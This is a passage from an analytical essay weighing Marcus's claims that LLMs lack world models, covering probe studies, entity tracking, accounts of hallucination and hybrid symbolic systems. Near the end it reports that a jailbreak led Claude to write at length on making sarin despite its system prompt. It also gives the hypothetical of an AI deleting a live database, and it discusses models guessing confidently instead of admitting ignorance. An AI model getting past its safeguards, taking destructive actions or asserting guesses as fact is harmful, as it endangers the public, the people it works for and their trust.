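| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The networks trained on efficient routes broke down after a few unexpected turns, as Marcus would predict. Training on ten times as many routes of much the same kind brought no improvement, so the random-walk network was probably robust more because its routes were varied than because there were many of them. In Othello, the network trained on random games also passed Vafa and colleagues' tests and played near-perfect games despite forced detours, while the network trained on championship games failed.

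Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to true routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors can't explain the network's map. Yet the same network coped with detours on half its turns. Its map was incoherent but good enough for most driving, so it is hard to say in general how much incoherence disqualifies a world model.

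They ran a similar test on LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 therefore did not meet Marcus's demand for stability, which requires this kind of consistency.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks draw on a world model when they learn a new task. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them.

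A program that searches for formulas found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the mass from the planet's positions. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network did no better. It generalized poorly even on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, so its failure wasn't specific to the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude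 Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the force task, and most of the predictions were poor. That trial is weak evidence, since the prompt didn't tell the LLMs that the numbers were forces.

The paper's Othello results are more favourable to the networks than its main conclusion suggests. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves, as if the networks had recovered just "enough of" the board to predict moves. But training on Othello moves also helped with new questions about the board. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, identified which colour held more squares 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% if it hadn't.

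### From boards to language

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places from LLMs' internal activity, and argued that LLMs learn "literal world models". Marcus accepted the results but not the conclusion. He pointed out that their map put many cities in the Atlantic, and that simpler methods had recovered rough geography from text as early as 2009. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, so word statistics alone will place them near each other.

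Ernest Davis suggested testing whether the LLM uses the map by asking it for the distance between a city that the map wrongly puts in the ocean and one that the map places correctly. If the LLM used the map, its answer would reflect the wrong location. Davis bet at "very long odds" that it wouldn't, and he and Marcus concluded that the map is not a model. The Othello edits provide the kind of evidence they wanted. For the map, though, Davis offered only a prediction, and the probe rather than the LLM may have misplaced the city.

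Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt studied how LLMs handle simple facts that relate two things. In Marcus's summary, they argue that LLMs can faithfully encode a small set of such facts but can't faithfully decode them. That would mean an LLM can contain the right information and still give the wrong answer, which counts against the strong claim that LLMs have no model of the world at all. Marcus suspects that encoding will also fail as the facts become more numerous and more complex.

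### Boxes and drawers

Two studies from 2026 test the ability to keep track of things as they change, which Marcus said GPT-2 lacked when it lost track of the dry cleaning. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside ordinary LLMs, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each test describes the contents of seven boxes and some changes to them, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", then asks what one box contains.

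If an LLM kept a running record of the boxes, a probe should be able to find every object's location. In CodeLlama, probes for the location of the objects mentioned were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the LLM gathers the relevant information when the question arrives, and doesn't update a record of the boxes as it reads. Their probes examined one position in the text at a time, so they could have missed a record spread over many positions.

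They also found out how CodeLlama handles removals. It attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box and not just the one it left. This usually works, because the standard test never has two objects of the same kind. Tang and colleagues predicted where it would fail and wrote new tests:

| New test | CodeLlama-13B failures | Llama-3.1-70B failures |
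|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then ask about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill; remove one pill, then ask about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, put it in another box, then ask about that box | 62% | 1% |

The error with the two pills can't be explained as a charitable reading of the instruction, although the error with the hat might be, since a person might also take the hat out of the wrong box if they assumed the instruction contained a slip. Cancelling the tag inside the network brought the missing pill back in roughly three quarters of the failed cases, so the tag was the main cause. This is some of the best evidence for Marcus's weaker claim, because it identifies a fragile mechanism and predicts its mistakes in advance.

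*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports a more favourable result from tests with short stories. In a typical story, Emma puts a wallet in a bag, moves the wallet to a box and glances out of the window. People then said or chose where the wallet was. For most of the LLMs, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which Emma later takes the wallet from the box and one in which she takes it from the bag.

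The 48 people Drożdż and Heilbron recruited were right 79% of the time when choosing between options. When they had to name the place, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they saw. Pythia, a family of open models, matched human accuracy at 410 million weights, about a quarter the size of the largest GPT-2. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion weights each, were almost perfect at every level of difficulty. Replacing the wallet with a made-up "gallel", or with "happiness", changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models' answers didn't depend only on where wallets usually go.

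The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because people had 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer, apparently from memory, while an LLM can consult the whole text. The questions are also only about where an object is, and an LLM can answer them without a running record by finding the last place someone put it. That fits what Tang and colleagues saw. Still, small models without instruction training did no better than chance when they had to name the place, although their probabilities favoured the right one. GPT-2's answer about the dry cleaning could have had the same cause. If so, it showed less about what GPT-2 had represented than Marcus supposed.

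### Is Othello the only solid result?

In June 2025, Marcus wrote that Othello was "the only solid result" he had seen for a network that reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. He called even that result "alleged" and said he knew of no other case, including more complicated games, where anyone had derived a world model from a network. Four months earlier, Mitchell had noted similar evidence from networks trained on chess and simple mazes, though she thought these too might rely on bags of heuristics. Marcus's statement about games was therefore doubtful when he made it.

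His statement is harder to fault for LLMs trained on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found internal records that affect the output. When they cancelled the signal linking a newly added object to its box, CodeLlama left that object out of its answer but still listed the others. This is an Othello-style edit in an ordinary LLM, and it refutes the claim that such models represent nothing about individual entities. But it concerns single facts, and Tang and colleagues didn't find a complete, continuously updated state when they looked for one. None of the later work shows the full and reliable model Marcus asked for.

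However, the models Tang and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024 and had to answer immediately. Newer systems often write out intermediate steps, and Tang and colleagues think this helps because the model has to track changes over shorter stretches of text. A system that writes down the contents of each box after every change has a record that anyone can read and correct, even if no probe can find one in its internal activity.

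## Does the lack of a world model cause hallucination, and would an explicit one cure it?

Marcus expects a record of that kind to prevent hallucination as well as lost objects. One of his main examples of hallucination is a short biography of his friend, the actor Harry Shearer, from Google's AI Overviews, which puts LLM-written summaries above search results. The biography, which Shearer sent him, called the actor British, although he comes from Los Angeles. It also invented a name for his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* and wrongly linked him to *Jaws*.

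### Filling in the blanks

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus compared an LLM's output to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made text. The template is roughly "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]". The network has learned which words tend to occur together, and Shearer's name occurs with Spinal Tap often enough for the network to fill in that blank correctly. His name also occurs near words such as "actor" and "comedian", which often occur near "British", so "British" becomes a likely nationality. A database would keep Shearer's nationality in his own record, where facts about other comedians couldn't affect it.

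Marcus explains a chatbot's claim that he owns a pet chicken called Henrietta in a similar way. Gary Oswalt illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title, and Marcus suspects that this was enough to produce the claim. In June 2025, Marcus added that such answers aren't stable, since ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American another, depending on small differences in context.

The mechanism is plausible, but Marcus inferred it from the output and didn't trace the error inside the network. It can be tested, though. If neighbouring words cause the error, LLMs should get the nationality wrong more often for Americans in professions full of British people than for equally famous Americans in other professions.

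### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination without mentioning world models. It argues that the errors begin in the first stage of training and survive the later stages because tests reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be inferred from a person's name, so a network can learn them only if the training text states them. That text is full of confident statements about birthdays, and a network that imitates it well will also produce confident dates for people it has no information about. When Kalai and colleagues asked the LLM DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

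They also prove a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the network hasn't seen at all. The proof assumes that the system's probabilities match the training text overall, but it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on any particular network design, so it would also apply to a system that stored every fact in a database and then had to imitate the text.

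Later training could teach the network to admit ignorance. However, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A random guess at someone's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, and any guess scores better on average than "I don't know", however small its chance of being right.

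Kalai and colleagues propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence that the test announces in advance. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the cost as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

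This shows what the best strategy is, but not how much hallucination the scoring causes. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced false answers. It does include a suggestive result from GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often they were right, and afterwards they matched less well. The network therefore had usable information about its own uncertainty, which later training partly obscured.

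Shearer's nationality is a hard case for this account. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the unavoidable errors to facts that lack repeated support in the training data, such as one-off details. But Marcus found thousands of articles about Shearer and where he grew up. The 2025 paper has a category for cases in which a network fits the facts badly despite having enough data, but the category doesn't explain why it fits this fact badly, whereas Marcus at least suggests a reason.

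### A refusal that switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for a mechanism behind hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They found signals, active by default, that push the model towards declining to answer. Other signals suppress this refusal when a question names someone familiar. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the familiarity signals, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

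A name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact in question. The researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name probably switched off the refusal even though the model lacked information about his papers. This account has direct evidence from inside a network, which the other two lack, but the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

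The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Where false answers should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: word associations | Details in which someone differs from similar people | A record that the system looks up |
| Kalai and colleagues: rewarded guessing | Facts that the training text seldom repeats | Tests that penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know" |
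| Lindsey and colleagues: familiarity signal | Obscure questions about familiar names | A refusal that depends on the fact and not just the name |

These explanations can also all be true of the same mistake. Shearer's name may have switched off a refusal, years of scoring that rewards guesses may have weakened that refusal, and word associations may have supplied "British".

### How often do models guess?

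The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

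Suppose two models each knew half the answers. One with a rate of 59% would answer 29.5% of all the questions falsely, and one with a rate of 4% would answer only 2% falsely. All four models are LLMs, and if none of them has a built-in database of facts, the lack of one can't explain the difference between them. How readily a model guesses matters a great deal, as Kalai and colleagues would expect.

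But the rate doesn't measure how much information a model has stored, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon may be good at detecting which answers it lacks, or it may just be cautious and decline questions it would have got right. The four models also come from three companies and didn't all run at the same effort setting, so comparing them can't settle the causal claim. That would take a test that keeps the stored information the same and changes only the reward for guessing. Marcus can also reasonably argue that a model that declines a question still lacks the answer, which a database might supply.

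### Would a database stop it?

A database would stop some errors. In 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list that paired real authors with books that don't exist. Marcus points out that the Library of Congress could have supplied a list of who wrote what. A program that checked every title against such a list would have caught the invented ones.

However, a record helps only if the system consults it. AI Overviews draws on search results, so it probably had access to the correct facts about Shearer when it called him British. Marcus also cites a test of 60 questions about CNN articles, in which the models received the articles along with the questions. They still hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. He calls this pathetic for an open-book exam, but it is also a problem for his explanation, because these models had the record. He could answer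 that an article is only text until a system turns it into a model of who did what. In that case the difficulty is in turning text into a model, and a database wouldn't remove it.

Davis and Marcus dismissed Gurnee and Tegmark's map because they doubted that the LLM used it, and an explicit model would be no more helpful if the system didn't use it. Explicit records can also be wrong. If the database listed Shearer as British, the system would make that mistake every time instead of only sometimes.

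Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate, made up of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and a rule to output "I don't know" for everything else. The rule is what prevents false answers, so the example supports Marcus less than it may appear to. The system would still never hallucinate without the database, though it would be useless, but if the rule were removed it would have to invent something whenever a question fell outside its records. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, similarly explains that no system will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions are unanswerable, but that any system can abstain.

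Marcus's explanation that LLMs hallucinate because they lack such databases is therefore too simple. A missing or badly stored fact makes a false answer possible, and training affects whether the model gives one or responds "I don't know."

### The four-part remedy

Marcus wants explicit models for more than factual accuracy. In the 2020 paper, he proposed four ingredients for reliable AI, and one of his examples shows their purpose. At noon, a child is alone in a room with a closed jar containing a cookie. At 12:05, the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. People infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar.

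To work this out, a system needs a *cognitive model* that lists the child, the jar and the cookie and records where each was at each time. It needs general *knowledge*, such as that things don't escape from closed jars and that food ends up inside whoever eats it. It needs *reasoning* to combine the two and infer, for example, that the child must have taken the cookie out before eating it but could have closed the jar before or after. Marcus also thinks it needs a *hybrid architecture*, which joins neural networks to operations on symbols. A symbolic rule such as y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers that weren't in the system's training data, but symbols alone provide no way of learning. The networks would do that, helped by built-in frameworks for space, time and causality.

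Cyc, which Lenat launched in 1984, came closest to showing how this might work. For *Romeo and Juliet*, it listed moments in the plot and what each character knew and intended at each one. It combined this with everyday knowledge, such as what poison does, to draw complex inferences. But building Cyc by hand took thousands of person-years. Marcus conceded that "the payoff has not been compelling" and that nobody had automated building such models.

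Marcus wrote that it would be a major step forward if a system could read a plot summary from Wikipedia and build the model itself. LLMs can now do at least a rough version of this. Given a summary, they will list the characters, the events and who knows what, in whatever format a reasoning program needs. But if an LLM misreads the summary, the list will be wrong too.

Others doubt that explicit models are necessary. According to Quanta Magazine, handcrafted models like SHRDLU's failed to scale up to realistic settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s, saying that "the world is its own best model". That works when a robot can look at the thing in question, but not when the thing is out of sight, like clothes that someone left at the dry cleaner's.

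Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, doubts that even people have the models Marcus describes. He thinks they have messy patterns of thought that resemble such models when they work well. If he is right, people are a counterexample to any version of the necessity claim that requires tidy records. Marcus has some contrary evidence from a 1999 study, in which he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognize it in syllables they had never heard. This suggests that people use abstract rules from an early age, but it doesn't show that they keep records of the world.

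Marcus allowed in 2020 that a neural network might turn out to carry out operations on symbols without its designers intending it or knowing about it. He would count finding such operations in a successful network as a victory for both symbols and neural networks, and finding none as a defeat for symbols. His claim can therefore be proved wrong in principle, but nobody can yet analyze a large network thoroughly enough to apply the test.

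### Files, code and proof checkers

Many LLMs can now search the web, run programs and save files. If an LLM records in a file what each of the seven boxes contains, consults the file before each answer and updates it after each change, the whole system has a world model in Marcus's sense, even if the network doesn't. Lean does something similar for mathematics. At each step of a proof, it tracks the assumptions and what the user still has to prove, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow.

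Marcus regards such combinations as progress toward the approach he advocates. In 2025, he pointed to the chess program Stockfish, in which a neural network evaluates positions while ordinary code represents the board and generates the legal moves. He called web search only a partial workaround for the lack of a database. In 2026, he welcomed the symbolic code in Claude Code and stressed how much Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean. The necessity claim predicts that adding explicit structure will make LLMs more reliable, so he can fairly cite these successes as evidence for it.

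They are also evidence against another claim he made in 2020, that there was "no obvious way to connect" networks like GPT-2 to more sophisticated systems for reasoning and model building. He thought researchers might do better to work on cognitive models than on improving word prediction. Better word prediction later produced networks that could write programs and formal proofs, which made them easy to connect to symbolic tools.

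People wrote Lean's rules and Stockfish's board representation, just as they wrote Cyc's models. Everyday life has no equivalent of Lean, so an LLM has to decide for itself what to record and when to look at it. To test the necessity claim, researchers could give the same LLM long everyday tasks with and without files to write in. If it were just as reliable without the files, Marcus would have to argue that the network had learned a structured model of its own.

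### The companies building world models

Some investors are funding a different approach. Dina reports that LeCun left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for his company AMI, which is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

Marcus agrees with LeCun that AI needs world models, but not about how to build them. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quotes him as saying that LeCun has "what appears to be an ego-related mental block against classical symbolic AI". The reader calls this unfair, arguing that LeCun avoids hand-written rules for the scientific reason that a system should discover the rules from data. If AMI succeeds without explicit symbols, Marcus will have been right that AI needs world models but probably wrong that they must be symbolic.

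### Keeping to instructions

Marcus also argues that Claude can't reliably enforce its safety instructions because it can't relate their words to a model of human biology or of the conversation it is in. He notes that in 2025 its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company puts before every conversation with its chatbot, told it not to provide information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Yet the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such rules, made Claude produce page after page on how to make the nerve agent sarin.

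But understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it. People with excellent models of the world still break rules, sometimes because someone has persuaded them to. A system that can write pages about making sarin could very probably also identify sarin as a chemical weapon. If so, the jailbreak worked because training hadn't made the instruction strong enough to withstand the user's request, and a better model of chemistry would only make the pages more accurate. Writing the rule as explicit code wouldn't be enough either, because some part of the system would still have to recognize a disguised request for sarin.

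A weaker version of Marcus's argument holds up better. A system that loses track of its situation can break an instruction by accident, for example by deleting a live database that it has mistaken for the test copy. A reliable record of which database is live would help prevent that mistake. Marcus wrote in 2020 that trustworthy AI requires values and good engineering practice as well as reliability.
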